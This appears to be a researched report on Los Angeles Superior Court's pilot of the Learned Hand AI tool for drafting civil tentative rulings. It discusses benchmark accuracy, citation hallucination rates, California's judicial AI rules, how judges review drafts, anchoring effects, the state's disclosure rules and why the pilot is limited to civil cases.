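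The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. When the products answered, their accuracy averaged about 80%. Graders could award part marks, so this does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers may have lost marks because they tended to give short answers that left out points in the model answer. The lawyers still did better than the products on four of the ten types of question.

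An AI product can misread a question before it cites anything. One question from California asked about remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question, missed the right statute or did both, and scored from 3% to 80%. A research attorney could catch such a misreading quickly, but only by thinking about what the question meant.

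The report is a weaker guide to the whole market. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore favour products whose makers liked the results. The test also differed considerably from the work in Los Angeles. Its questions were short, usually named the jurisdiction to search and allowed no follow-up, and none required reading a case file or weighing two opposing briefs.

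Evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Lawfare reports that the best model scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and that, in a blinded study, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of their peers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) objects that professors' preferences are a poor way to evaluate reliability, and describes each existing study as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that even within legal research, hallucinations vary substantially with the type of question.

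Liu and colleagues also tested how often models produce false citations. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model, which produced more than 8,000 case citations. The share that were invented or attached to the wrong case name fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a ruling with 40 citations would contain about two or three false ones before any checking. Learned Hand may use better models and gives them documents to work from, so its rate could be much lower. But the rise is a reason for the court to repeat its tests whenever the company changes a model.

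Summaries also need to be checked for omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), a paper on summaries of sworn testimony, assumes that some errors are unavoidable and focuses on showing reviewers the omissions and unsupported claims. In the bakery's case, a reviewer would see a warning that the draft never mentions paragraph 14.

### Learned Hand's own testing

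The company had published no results from its accuracy and bias tests when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May 2026, and it does not appear to have published any by early December. Klapper told CalMatters that "people have tested" the product for bias, but the report does not identify them, describe their method, or give their findings, so it is unclear what kind of bias they looked for.

Accuracy and bias need separate tests. A tool could cite every case correctly and still miss plaintiffs' excuses more often than defendants' arguments. That pattern would make the bakery lose, but an overall accuracy score would not reveal it. A useful report would count the errors that favoured each side, separately for each type of motion. It would also compare parties with lawyers to those without, because the tool depends heavily on what the parties file.

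In an earlier pilot at the Michigan Supreme Court, users benchmarked the tool against the court's own work from past cases, according to a press release about the company's contract with the court (Learned Hand, 2025). This is a sensible first test because the court already knows those cases well. But somebody still has to work out which was right when the tool and the court disagree, and both may have missed the same point when they agree. A state supreme court also deals mainly with appeals, so even an excellent result in Michigan would be little evidence of how the tool handles a demurrer in Los Angeles.

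## How judges are required to review the output

Judges in the pilot must "review and edit the draft before adopting tentative rulings", according to the Los Angeles Times, whose wording Briefly reproduces. This rule is the court's main answer to the worry that software will decide cases, and it applies after the tool has proposed a result.

Court officials have not explained publicly what counts as a review. Spending an afternoon checking a draft against the case file and spending five minutes correcting its tone could both be described as reviewing and editing it. Officials also have not disclosed how long reviews take, whether the court keeps the original drafts so that someone could trace the edits, or whether anyone audits them. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a sitting California judge who wants courts to debate these tools openly, argues that review must be "genuine rather than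 perfunctory". Schwartz notes that early reporting on the state's pilots did not show the courts publicly addressing whether judges would independently evaluate the briefs, the evidence and the AI's work.

It is also unclear how often judges have applied the rule. In June, Riff disputed reports that Los Angeles judges were already using the tool to write orders, according to Daily Journal. A month earlier, Slayton had listed help with tentative rulings among the tool's uses. Both could be right if judges have been producing practice drafts without adopting any of them. In that case, the rule has rarely applied so far and matters mainly as a plan for wider use.

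### Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80

Two state texts underlie the court's own rule. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, adopted both in July 2025. Rule 10.430 requires every court that does not ban generative AI to have a policy on its use and lists what the policy must contain. Standard 10.80 is addressed to judicial officers. The Judicial Council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains the full wording of both. Apart from their clauses on disclosure, the two texts cover the same risks in almost the same words.

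Under a court's policy, people who use AI material must take "reasonable steps" to verify it, correct any errors or hallucinations, and remove biased, offensive or harmful content. They may not enter confidential or other nonpublic information into a public AI system or use AI to discriminate unlawfully. The standard uses "should" instead of "must" and adds that judges should check AI material that others prepare for them. A judge who receives an AI-assisted memo from a research attorney therefore shouldn't assume that the attorney's check was enough.

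The duty of accuracy does not explicitly cover completeness, because the state task force that wrote the rule removed a reference to it from the draft. According to the task force's report, which appears with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), it wanted people to be able to tell whether a judge or staff member had met the duty. That is understandable, since nobody can list everything a draft might have mentioned. But a draft that omitted the supplier's email in the bakery case could satisfy both this duty and the tool's automatic checks.

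A judge working on one motion would also miss some kinds of bias. A reviewer can delete an offensive phrase, but a tendency to frame slip-and-fall cases in the defendant's favour would show up only across many drafts.

The rule bans entering nonpublic information into a "public" system, defined as any system that lets outsiders see what the court uploads or use it to train AI. A commercial product can fall outside the definition if its terms rule out both. For Learned Hand, the relevant terms would include those between the company and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models process the text. The company's employees might not count as outsiders, because the definition of court staff includes contractors. Much of a civil file is open to the public, but files can also contain sealed exhibits, medical records and account numbers.

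### Which duties bind a judge

Judges' adjudicative work is covered by the standard, not by courts' own policies. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) has adopted this split almost word for word. In Los Angeles, a research attorney who asks Learned Hand to draft a ruling on the supermarket's motion must therefore take reasonable steps to verify the draft, while a judge who asks for the same draft *should* do so but is not required to.

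Rule 1.5, in the Judicial Council of California's *California Rules of Court 2026* (2026), defines "must" as mandatory and "should" as "a preference or a nonbinding recommendation", and it describes standards as guidelines or goals. But Slayton has said that judges are "bound by" Standard 10.80. KFI AM 640 also reports him as saying that state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of AI, which the standard only recommends. Under rule 1.5, the standard alone doesn't bind judges, so he may have been speaking loosely, or the court may expect the six judges to treat it as binding.

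Judges get the weaker instruction even though they have the power to decide, and the task force considered a stronger one. Of the 19 comments it received, six called for a complete ban on using AI for adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders, and one asked for the judges' provisions to be mandatory. The task force replied that this was a matter for the California Code of Judicial Ethics, which binds judges. The code forbids them to consider facts from outside the evidence or to give up their responsibility to decide cases personally. The task force therefore believed that the code "likely" prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions for them.

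This is probably the closest thing to a legal limit on what Learned Hand may do, and it is hard to apply. A draft tentative ruling closely resembles an opinion someone else has written for the judge, but so does a research attorney's draft, and California judges have used those for decades. The task force thought it uncontroversial that judges should not ask ChatGPT to decide an issue or draft an opinion. It was less sure about using AI to research and outline legal arguments, and it left such questions to judges' discretion and to the state Supreme Court's ethics committees. The review-and-edit rule may keep the pilot within the limit, on the theory that a draft the judge has reworked is the judge's own.

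Courts elsewhere prohibit delegation in their AI policies. The D.C. Courts, for example, tell users that they "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool", according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. This rule is clearer than California's approach, but it doesn't specify how much a judge must read to avoid delegating.

Some commenters also asked the task force to require recordkeeping, documentation and training. The task force left these requirements out because the invitation to comment had not expressly covered those topics. As a result, neither the rule nor the standard requires the Los Angeles court to keep the tool's drafts or log what judges change.

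### Three levels of review

The least demanding kind of review is checking the citations by hand, which the tool already does automatically. Klapper emphasizes the links that help judges do this, saying you "can actually verify it yourself".

Some federal judges who use AI routinely check its citations. Xavier Rodriguez requires staff in his chambers to get his approval for any new AI tool and to run AI-generated content through Westlaw or Lexis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Allison Goddard uses AI for some first drafts of orders and checks them for invented cases before issuing them, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, which Rodriguez co-authored, more than 60% had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about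 22% used one daily or weekly, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported.

A more demanding review compares the draft's reasoning with the file. The judge reads the briefs and the important evidence and checks whether the draft answers the parties' arguments. This could expose an omission that a citation check would not, such as the missing witness in the supermarket case.

In the most demanding approach, the judge reads the papers and decides provisionally who should win and why before looking at the tool's draft. If the judge expected to deny the supermarket's motion and the draft grants it, either the judge or the tool has probably missed something. The disagreement gives the judge a reason to go back to the file, which a judge with no prior view would not have.

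The pilot's rule probably requires judges to check citations and arguably to compare the draft with the file. As officials have described it, the rule does not require judges to form their own view before reading the draft, which would take a lot of time if done for every motion. Judge Schwartz has about 890 unlimited civil cases and 40 limited ones, and shares one research attorney with two other assignments. A judge with that workload may be tempted to save time by reading less, especially when the draft looks finished.

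A column in the Daily Journal argues that such worries set too high a standard, because professional responsibility has never required the person in charge to redo everything a competent assistant does. Judges, for example, supervise law clerks without repeating their research. The test the column proposes is whether the tool suited the task, whether someone exercised independent judgment and whether the level of review was reasonable.

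This is a fair point about a judge's time, but it depends on the assistant being competent and having read the papers. That may stop being true if research attorneys begin with the tool's draft. A reasonable minimum would be that at least one person reads the briefs and key evidence independently of the tool, and that the judge knows who did.

### Schlegel's order of work

In *AI in Chambers*, Schlegel (2025), a judge on a Louisiana appeal court, divides the work on a case into ten phases and allows no AI in the first. In that phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does some preliminary research, settles the direction of the analysis and considers whether the case is suitable for AI.

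The tool then writes a bench memo that summarises the arguments without taking a position. The judge tests how well the tool has understood the case by asking it for the strongest argument for each side. The judge also asks which facts one party emphasises and the other ignores, and the answer might well include the shopper's witness. Chambers record any mistakes to learn which kinds of argument the tool handles badly.

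The tool drafts a ruling only in the fifth phase, after the judge has set a position. Schlegel's sample prompt includes an instruction to grant or deny the request and a blank for the judge's reasons. After rounds of editing and a final AI review, a person checks the citations and confirms that the record supports every factual statement.

As officials and the company have described the Los Angeles pilot, someone uploads the papers, the tool returns an analysis and possibly a draft, and the judge reviews and edits the output. Judges can read the briefs first, and some of the six may always do, but the announced rule applies only once a draft exists. In Schlegel's procedure, the judge gives the tool a conclusion to write up, while a Los Angeles judge may be revising a conclusion the tool generated.

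In Schlegel's version for a whole court, the software enforces the order of the steps. Right after the automatic checks of citations and deadlines, a law clerk or staff member must certify that they have considered the parties' papers and completed an initial analysis before the system will produce even a timeline. The lock on the drafting tools is the second barrier.

A court could add such barriers to Learned Hand, but a certificate shows only that someone ticked a box. Requiring the reviewer to type a note of two or three sentences on the likely outcome and the reasons would provide better evidence of review. The note would take a few minutes for someone who had read the papers but would be difficult to write without reading them. The court could also compare it with the tool's draft and the final ruling.

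Schlegel's guide has limits as a model for Los Angeles. It describes one judge's evolving practice, and Schlegel offers it as a starting point rather than a tested method. Schlegel wrote it for appeals but thinks trial judges could adapt it, particularly for routine motions with limited filings. Schlegel warns that some commercial AI tools may struggle with large or complex records, which are common in summary judgment motions.

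### Anchoring and the order of reading

KFI AM 640 quotes a Los Angeles judge outside the pilot as warning that judges who see the draft first may find that "psychologically that has become your reference point", even if they do not adopt it.

There is good evidence that a first figure can have this effect on judges. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich ran the experiment Dominguez Braswell cites, with 167 federal magistrate judges, and published it in 2001 as *Inside the Judicial Mind*. In the part on anchoring, the judges estimated damages for a man who had been badly hurt by a truck. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The argument was very weak given the man's injuries, but the judges who considered it awarded $882,000 on average, while the others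 awarded $1,249,000. Thinking about an irrelevant threshold seems to have lowered the awards by 29%.

Unlike a bare number, a draft ruling gives reasons. Good reasons should influence the judge, just as a good brief should. The danger is that judges will also follow drafts that are wrong.

Ujué Agudo and colleagues came closer to this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw the advice before making their own judgment and others afterwards. Incorrect advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. This supports Schlegel's order of work, although the simulations were much simpler than a real motion and the advice came without pages of legal reasoning.

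Experiments with legal work have had more encouraging results for the quality of the final product. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to complete six legal tasks with a specialised legal AI tool, an OpenAI reasoning model or no AI. Both tools generally improved the students' work. On five of the six tasks, productivity rose by roughly 38% to 115% with the specialised tool and by 34% to 140% with the OpenAI model. Work done with the specialised tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with the OpenAI model contained more. But the students were producing their own work with the tools' help, so the experiment did not test whether a polished draft with the wrong conclusion would mislead them.

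None of the three studies gave practising judges a complete AI draft of a ruling, so they cannot show how large the effect would be in Los Angeles. But they suggest that the order of reading matters and that requiring judges to edit the draft afterwards may not undo its influence.

Editing is a poor measure of independent judgment. One judge might study the file for two days, find that the draft is right and change nothing, while another might rewrite every paragraph for style without questioning the result. Read literally, the court's rule would be broken by the first judge and satisfied by the second. Substantive changes, such as a different outcome, a different legal ground or an answer to an argument the draft ignored, are better evidence. But a judge who rarely makes them might simply be getting good drafts. The court could test this by giving judges deliberately flawed drafts on motions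 decided long ago and counting how many flaws they catch.

### Two federal orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two federal judges had to withdraw or replace rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. His opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

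Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible. In replies he released in October 2025, both acknowledged it had played a part. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Neither ruling had gone through the chambers' usual review before it went out.

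Both chambers had a review process, and it failed because people skipped it. A court that relies on review needs a way to confirm it happened, such as a log or a second person's sign-off. Wingate responded by requiring a second, independent review of every draft and printed copies of the cited cases. The two episodes provide less evidence about whether a judge who reads an AI draft carefully will find its mistakes.

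Lawyers caught the errors in both cases, but only after the orders had gone out. In Los Angeles, a tentative ruling could let lawyers catch errors before an order goes out. UCLA law professors expect more judges to make mistakes with AI, according to CalMatters.

### Correcting a bad ruling

If no one catches a mistake at the hearing, the losing party can ask the same judge to reconsider. In California, the party must generally ask within ten days of receiving notice of the order and offer new or different facts, circumstances or law. Suppose the judge grants the supermarket summary judgment after overlooking a statement from the shopper's witness. The statement was already in the file, so it isn't new. But judges can correct their own errors before entering final judgment, and the shopper's lawyer could point out the oversight and suggest that the judge correct it.

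The shopper could also appeal once the court entered judgment. An appeal court reviews summary judgment afresh, without deferring to the trial judge's reasoning. It would decide whether the witness's evidence created a real dispute, and it would not matter much whether a judge, an attorney or a language model had overlooked that evidence. An appeal is a strong remedy for a wrong result, but it is slow and many litigants can't afford it.

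Appeal is a weaker safeguard where the law gives the trial judge discretion. The pilot also covers approval of class-action settlements, where the judge must decide whether the terms are fair to the class members, most of whom are absent. Appeals courts usually overturn such a decision only if the judge abused that discretion, because they assume the judge weighed the terms. If the judge mostly accepted the assessment in the tool's draft, the appeals court may end up deferring to the software.

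Suing a judge for relying on AI is not a realistic option. In August 2026, Gloria Navarro, a federal judge in Nevada, dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a lawsuit against a state judge, in a decision that Reason published in part. The plaintiff alleged that the state judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, and argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a "judicial act". Navarro held that judicial immunity applied because issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, the dispute concerned a case before that judge, and nobody alleged that the events had happened outside chambers. She did not decide whether the allegation about AI was true.

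Navarro's decision is not binding on California courts, but judicial immunity is broad there too. It exists to let judges decide cases without fear of lawsuits from the losing side, and it covers even malicious acts. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote about the case for Reason, notes that litigants can still raise such objections on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

The Commission on Judicial Performance handles judicial discipline in California. Kralik lists the possibility of facing charges there as one of the things that make human judges accountable. A judge who let software decide a case could in principle be charged with breaking the ethics code, even if the ruling was correct. But to prove that the software decided the case, the commission would probably need the tool's original draft and a record of the judge's edits, and the court has not said whether it keeps either.

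## Whether the tool is used on live cases and what litigants are told

The court's public statements conflict on whether the six judges use Learned Hand in live cases, where the judge has not yet decided the motion. How carefully a judge reviews the tool's draft matters to litigants mainly in these cases.

### Conflicting statements from March to June

| Date (2026) | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
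| 18 March | KFI AM 640, citing the Los Angeles Times | Civil judges are "now using" the tool to help summarise motions and draft tentative rulings. |
| 19 March | Daily Journal, on the court's announcement | Selected judges will get AI tools to help them prepare for and manage cases. |
| 26 May | Slayton, in CalMatters | Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. |
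| 26 May | A court spokesperson, in CalMatters | The court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, and is "several months, if not years" away from implementing it. |
| 26 May | The contract, as CalMatters describes it | The court may test the tool on live cases. |
| June | Riff, on a podcast | Los Angeles judges are not yet using the tool to write orders. |

The two officials' statements in May appeared in the same article, so a change of practice since March is unlikely to explain the conflict. The statements are compatible if judges have only used the tool to produce practice drafts. For example, a judge might ask it for a draft ruling on a summary judgment motion from last autumn and compare the draft with the ruling the court issued.

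The March reports fit this explanation less well, because judges don't need help preparing for motions they have already decided. But reporters may have described the court's plans for the tool as current use.

The spokesperson's wording is also consistent with the tool being used on live cases. "Testing" could mean only the court's formal evaluation of the tool's work on old motions, and "implementing" could mean giving the tool to the whole court. The six judges could then be using it on live motions every day. In that case the statement would be technically true but badly misleading, since the article was about whether litigants knew of the tool.

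A third possibility is that research attorneys use the tool for research and summaries on live motions but use it to draft rulings only on motions already decided. That fits what Slayton and Riff said, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's assurance that testing is separate from "live case environments".

The tool seems most likely to have been used for practice on decided motions in the first few months, because the spokesperson's statement is the most specific and Riff supervises the division. That may have changed since June, because the contract allows live testing and the court could have started it without a new agreement.

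A log of uploads would show whether the court used the tool on live cases, while the contract shows only what the court is allowed to do. For each motion, someone could compare the date staff gave the papers to the tool with the date of the ruling in the public case record. If any upload came before the ruling, the court used the tool on a live case. The log would need only case numbers and dates, so it would reveal nothing about a judge's reasoning.

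### What each account means for litigants

Testing the tool on a motion that has already been decided can't change the ruling or shorten anyone's wait. If the judge in the supermarket case denied summary judgment last year and the tool now produces a draft granting it, the shopper still goes to trial. If anything, the test takes up staff time that could go to other motions.

Testing the tool on old motions still carries a small risk of affecting live cases. A lawsuit often continues after a motion is decided, and a judge who reads the tool's analysis of an old demurrer may remember it when the same parties return for summary judgment. The court could avoid this by testing only on closed cases.

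In a live case, the tool could change the result in either direction. It might find a witness's testimony that a tired research attorney had missed, or it might leave that testimony out. It could also lead to an earlier ruling. The court therefore cannot claim, about the same motions, both that the tool poses no risk to litigants and that it benefits them. If the tool has been used only on motions already decided, it has put no litigant at risk but has not benefited any either.

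### The disclosure clause in Rule 10.430

State rules probably would not require the court to tell litigants about the tool, even if it were used on live cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025), a court's policy must require disclosure if the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The disclosure must name the system and describe how the court used it.

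The clause does not apply to a draft ruling that a judge has edited, because the ruling no longer consists entirely of AI output. The clause sets no minimum amount of editing, so on a literal reading one rewritten sentence would be enough to avoid it. Judges in the pilot must edit every draft before adopting it, so the clause will never apply to rulings by judges who follow that instruction. It also does not cover summaries and bench memos, however much of them the tool wrote, because they stay inside the court.

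The clause also doesn't cover judges' adjudicative work, which comes under Standard 10.80. Under that standard, judges only "should consider whether to disclose" their use of AI in content for the public. CalMatters found that the Los Angeles and Riverside courts' policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely with generative AI. The rule would have allowed both courts to adopt stricter policies.

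The state's first draft was broader. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) invited comments that spring on a proposal to require disclosure when AI output made up "a substantial portion" of a public work. If a research attorney drafted a ruling with Learned Hand and a judge edited it lightly, the ruling might well have met that test.

Twelve of the 19 commenters asked for changes to the disclosure provisions, according to the task force's report to the Judicial Council of California. Some wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, even in early drafts, while others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, and one asked whether it referred to a percentage of the text or to an important part, even a short one. The task force decided it was too early to define the term because courts were only beginning to find uses for AI, and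 chose "entirely" instead. It was thinking particularly of chatbots, since people should know when they are not dealing with a person.

The report acknowledges that the rule and the standard don't fit together well when a staff attorney writes part of a judge's ruling, because it may be unclear whether anyone has to disclose. The task force responded that such a narrow clause would rarely cause a conflict.

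Lamar Baker, a justice of the state Court of Appeal, objected to the standard for a different reason. He read it as allowing an appeals judge to upload the briefs to a nonpublic AI system, have it draft the opinion, read the result and file it without telling the parties or perhaps even the other judges on the panel. The task force responded by pointing to the ethics code. The code may limit what judges do with AI, but litigants would not learn from it when a judge had used AI.

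Baker wanted judges to keep AI out of their decisions for now, except possibly for the research functions of Lexis and Westlaw. If the state insisted on going ahead, he proposed something like a small pilot, with much more public information about what the participating courts were and were not doing. The Los Angeles pilot is small, but the court has not provided that information.

### The case for and against telling litigants

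Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases. In *Artificial Justice?*, written for the League of Women Voters in the Pasadena area, Zavala (2026) asked whether the public will know when AI has played a part in a ruling. Zavala suggests that voters ask candidates in Los Angeles judicial elections about AI.

Notice would let litigants object to the tool's use. Neither the rule nor the standard gives them a right to refuse it, so a judge could reject the objection, but objecting might still help. The shopper's lawyer, for example, could ask the judge to read the witness's statement itself and not just a summary. An experienced lawyer can ask for this even without notice, and can challenge a bad ruling no matter who drafted it, but a tenant without such a lawyer may assume that the judge has read everything.

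Notice could also help people find errors. Lawyers usually assume that the cases cited in a judge's ruling exist and support what the ruling says about them. A lawyer who knew that software had written the first draft would have an obvious reason to look them up. The two federal orders withdrawn in 2025 suggest that lawyers can find serious errors without notice, but a slightly misdescribed holding is easier to miss than a false quotation.

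The effect of disclosure on public trust is uncertain. The task force worried that people would take a label to mean that a document was unreliable or that no human had worked on it, even if the label said otherwise. A label might also discourage staff from harmless uses of AI. But a litigant who learns about the tool from a journalist may trust the court less than one who hears about it from the judge. Neither side has offered evidence from litigants in the pilot.

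The court's comparison of the tool with research attorneys could be used to argue against telling litigants about it, since judges don't announce which attorney worked on a motion or how much of the ruling is that attorney's work. But lawyers know that courts employ research attorneys, and ethics rules cover those attorneys' conflicts of interest. In 2023, the state's judicial ethics committee advised appeal justices to keep a staff attorney off a case if the attorney's earlier role in it would disqualify a justice, according to CJEO's *Past News and Announcements by Year*.

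Software can raise a similar problem. Learned Hand runs partly on Google's models, and Google could easily be sued in Los Angeles. The plaintiff might reasonably want to ask whether the judge should use the tool in that case, but can't without knowing about it.

Another objection to notifying litigants is that work in chambers is confidential. Judges need to be able to try out a position in a draft and then abandon it, and publishing the tool's drafts would make that harder. But litigants can be notified without publishing drafts. A one-sentence notice on the department's web page that the judge uses Learned Hand to summarise motions would reveal nothing about any particular case.

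Labels might also encourage meritless challenges, such as a losing party demanding to see the tool's draft or arguing on appeal that the software had decided the case. But secrecy does not prevent such claims. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade*, the failed lawsuit against a Nevada state judge, alleged that AI had made the ruling. According to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*, legal blogger Michael Berman found nothing in the court's summary of the complaint to support this. A court that routinely disclosed its use of AI could more easily answer unfounded suspicions.

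One superior court warned the task force that mandatory disclosure could be an administrative burden. That might be true of labeling every document in a large court, but a standing notice for six judges would take very little work. Litigants would learn less from the notice than from a label on each ruling, because the judge might not have used the tool on their motion. But they could at least ask whether the judge had, and nobody would have to decide how much AI text counts as substantial.

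### New disclosure rules in 2026

In June 2026, California's legislature considered requiring judges to disclose their use of AI. The proposal was part of Senator Tom Umberg's Senate Bill 574, which mainly regulates lawyers and arbitrators. The 22 June version would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they, or anyone else involved in researching or drafting a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) mentions the Los Angeles pilot in its background to the bill.

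This test was much broader than the one in Rule 10.430. If a research attorney had relied on Learned Hand's summary of the supermarket's motion, the judge would have had to disclose it, even after personally writing the entire ruling.

The proposal lasted about ten days. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 June, but only after Umberg agreed to amendments that removed the judges' duty, according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). The privacy committee took up those amendments the next day. At that hearing, Umberg said the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence", ComplexDiscovery reported.

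In place of the disclosure duty, the amended bill directed the Judicial Council to review Standard 10.80 publicly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this review would happen every two years. The change may reflect a disagreement about who should regulate judges. Adams and Klein, in *AI's impact in California courts*, describe a "full-blown governance dispute" that grew out of whether judges should use generative AI in their work.

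The bill became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Lawyers must now prepare to tell the court when they use any generative AI product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for documents they submit. The California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) explained this requirement before the governor signed the bill. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately, may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties.

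The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortly before the pilot is due to end. From then on, the shopper's lawyer must tell the judge if they used AI to write the opposition brief, but the law does not require the judge to tell the lawyer if they used Learned Hand to summarise it. Two things partly justify the difference: judges need to know how far to trust an advocate's brief, and they have their own ethics code. But the parties also have to trust the judge's reading of the file, and they cannot see how it was done.

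A judge in the pilot who uses the tool on a live case need only consider telling the parties. New ethics guidance or the Judicial Council's review could change that standard. The state Supreme Court committee that publishes ethics opinions for judges lists none on AI from 2023 to November 2025, though it issued advice on other subjects during that period.

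## Why the pilot is limited to civil cases and what the contract allows beyond them

The pilot has so far been limited to civil cases. Slayton told CalMatters that the tool won't move beyond the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable", and that the court must first find it effective there. The contract, however, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions, and would let the court use it on motions that can decide whether someone stays in prison.

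### The courtrooms and motions in the pilot

The court's public statements do not name the six judges or their courtrooms. Los Angeles assigns civil cases to judges by type, so a judge who hears evictions all day would test the tool on very different papers from one who handles class actions. The court sends most class actions to judges who specialise in complex cases. Approval of class-action settlements is one of the two motion types that officials have mentioned, so the pilot probably includes at least one of those judges. Riff supervises evictions as well as general civil cases, but officials have not said whether any eviction courtroom takes part.

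The other motion type is summary judgment. KFI AM 640 reports that the court will use the tool "primarily" on civil motions including these two, so the list may be longer. Legaltech Hub reports that the product can also handle demurrers and motions to compel, in which one side asks the judge to make the other hand over evidence. On the company's website, Kralik also found motions in limine, which are requests made before trial to keep evidence from the jury, and post-conviction relief, which belongs to criminal law.

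### The argument for starting with civil cases

The court has not published its reasons for starting with civil cases, but workload is probably one of them. Riff (2026), in *No 'Horror' here*, attributes the court's interest in AI to "vast increases in civil filings" over the past few years.

Safety is the more important reason for limiting the pilot to civil cases. The safety argument has three premises, each true of only some civil cases: nobody's liberty is at stake, motions are written and repetitive, and a court can correct its mistakes.

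Hochman, the district attorney, relies on the premise about liberty when he describes civil law as "everything other than liberty". This fits the supermarket case, because if the judge wrongly grants summary judgment, the shopper loses a chance at compensation but doesn't go to jail. The loss can still be severe, since a shopper too badly hurt to work may have no other way to pay for treatment. A tenant who loses an eviction case also stays out of jail but has to leave home.

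Some civil cases have high stakes, including those over restraining orders. In a harassment case, a California judge can order someone to stay away from a person, a home and a workplace for up to five years. The order also bars the restrained person from having guns, and violating it is a crime that can lead to jail. Wrongly refusing an order can be worse, because it leaves the person who asked for it unprotected. Officials have not listed restraining orders among the pilot's tasks.

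The premise about written, repetitive work is easier to defend. A summary judgment motion follows a fixed format and the legal test hardly changes, so a company can reuse one set of instructions many times. The court has also already decided many similar motions, which makes testing easier. But the facts differ from case to case. One slip-and-fall case may depend on a cleaning log and the next on whether a witness contradicted earlier testimony, and a tool that had learned the usual pattern could miss the detail that makes a case unusual.

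Restraining orders don't fit this description either. The judge often decides on a temporary order within a day, usually without hearing from the other side, and holds a hearing about three weeks later. Much of the evidence is what the two people say in court, which a tool that reads files would not have.

Self-represented defendants pose a similar problem. A tenant can answer an eviction lawsuit by ticking boxes on a printed form, for instance to claim that the landlord failed to make repairs. The proof may be photographs on a phone that the tenant plans to show the judge at the hearing. If the landlord's lawyer files a full motion with exhibits, the tool will have the landlord's complete argument but only a ticked box from the tenant. An accurate summary of these filings could still make the tenant's case look hopeless.

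The remaining premise, that courts can correct their mistakes, depends on somebody noticing the mistake and having time to fix it. The shopper has both if a lawyer is handling the case, though an appeal usually takes more than a year. Evictions move much faster. A landlord can bring a summary judgment motion on five days' notice, compared with 81 in an ordinary civil case. An appeal does not automatically stop the eviction, so another family might be living in the apartment by the time a higher court found the mistake.

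Defendants without lawyers are the least likely to notice an error. According to Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts*, many people cannot find or afford a lawyer, and some have called this a crisis. The state must provide a lawyer for a criminal defendant who faces prison and cannot pay for one, but most civil litigants have no such right. In this one respect, a criminal trial court might be a safer place to test the tool, because a lawyer on each side would check the judge's tentative ruling for mistakes.

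Class-action settlements have a different weakness: both sides want the judge to approve the deal, so neither has much reason to point out a flaw in a draft order approving it. The class members, whose claims the settlement would end, are mostly absent. Schwartz (2026), in *Return to the cave*, argues that AI could help judges find errors and protect absent or vulnerable parties when nobody is contesting the matter. A tool that listed every reason to reject a settlement would serve that purpose, but one that drafted an approval order from the parties' joint papers could make errors harder to find and leave absent class members less protected.

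The argument for starting with civil cases is therefore strongest for disputes about money between two parties with lawyers. The court could have matched the pilot's limit to that argument by excluding evictions, restraining orders and any motion in which one side has no lawyer. But this would also have excluded the cases in which a tool that found a defence the tenant had overlooked would be most valuable, because a judge gets the least help from the briefs when a litigant is self-represented.

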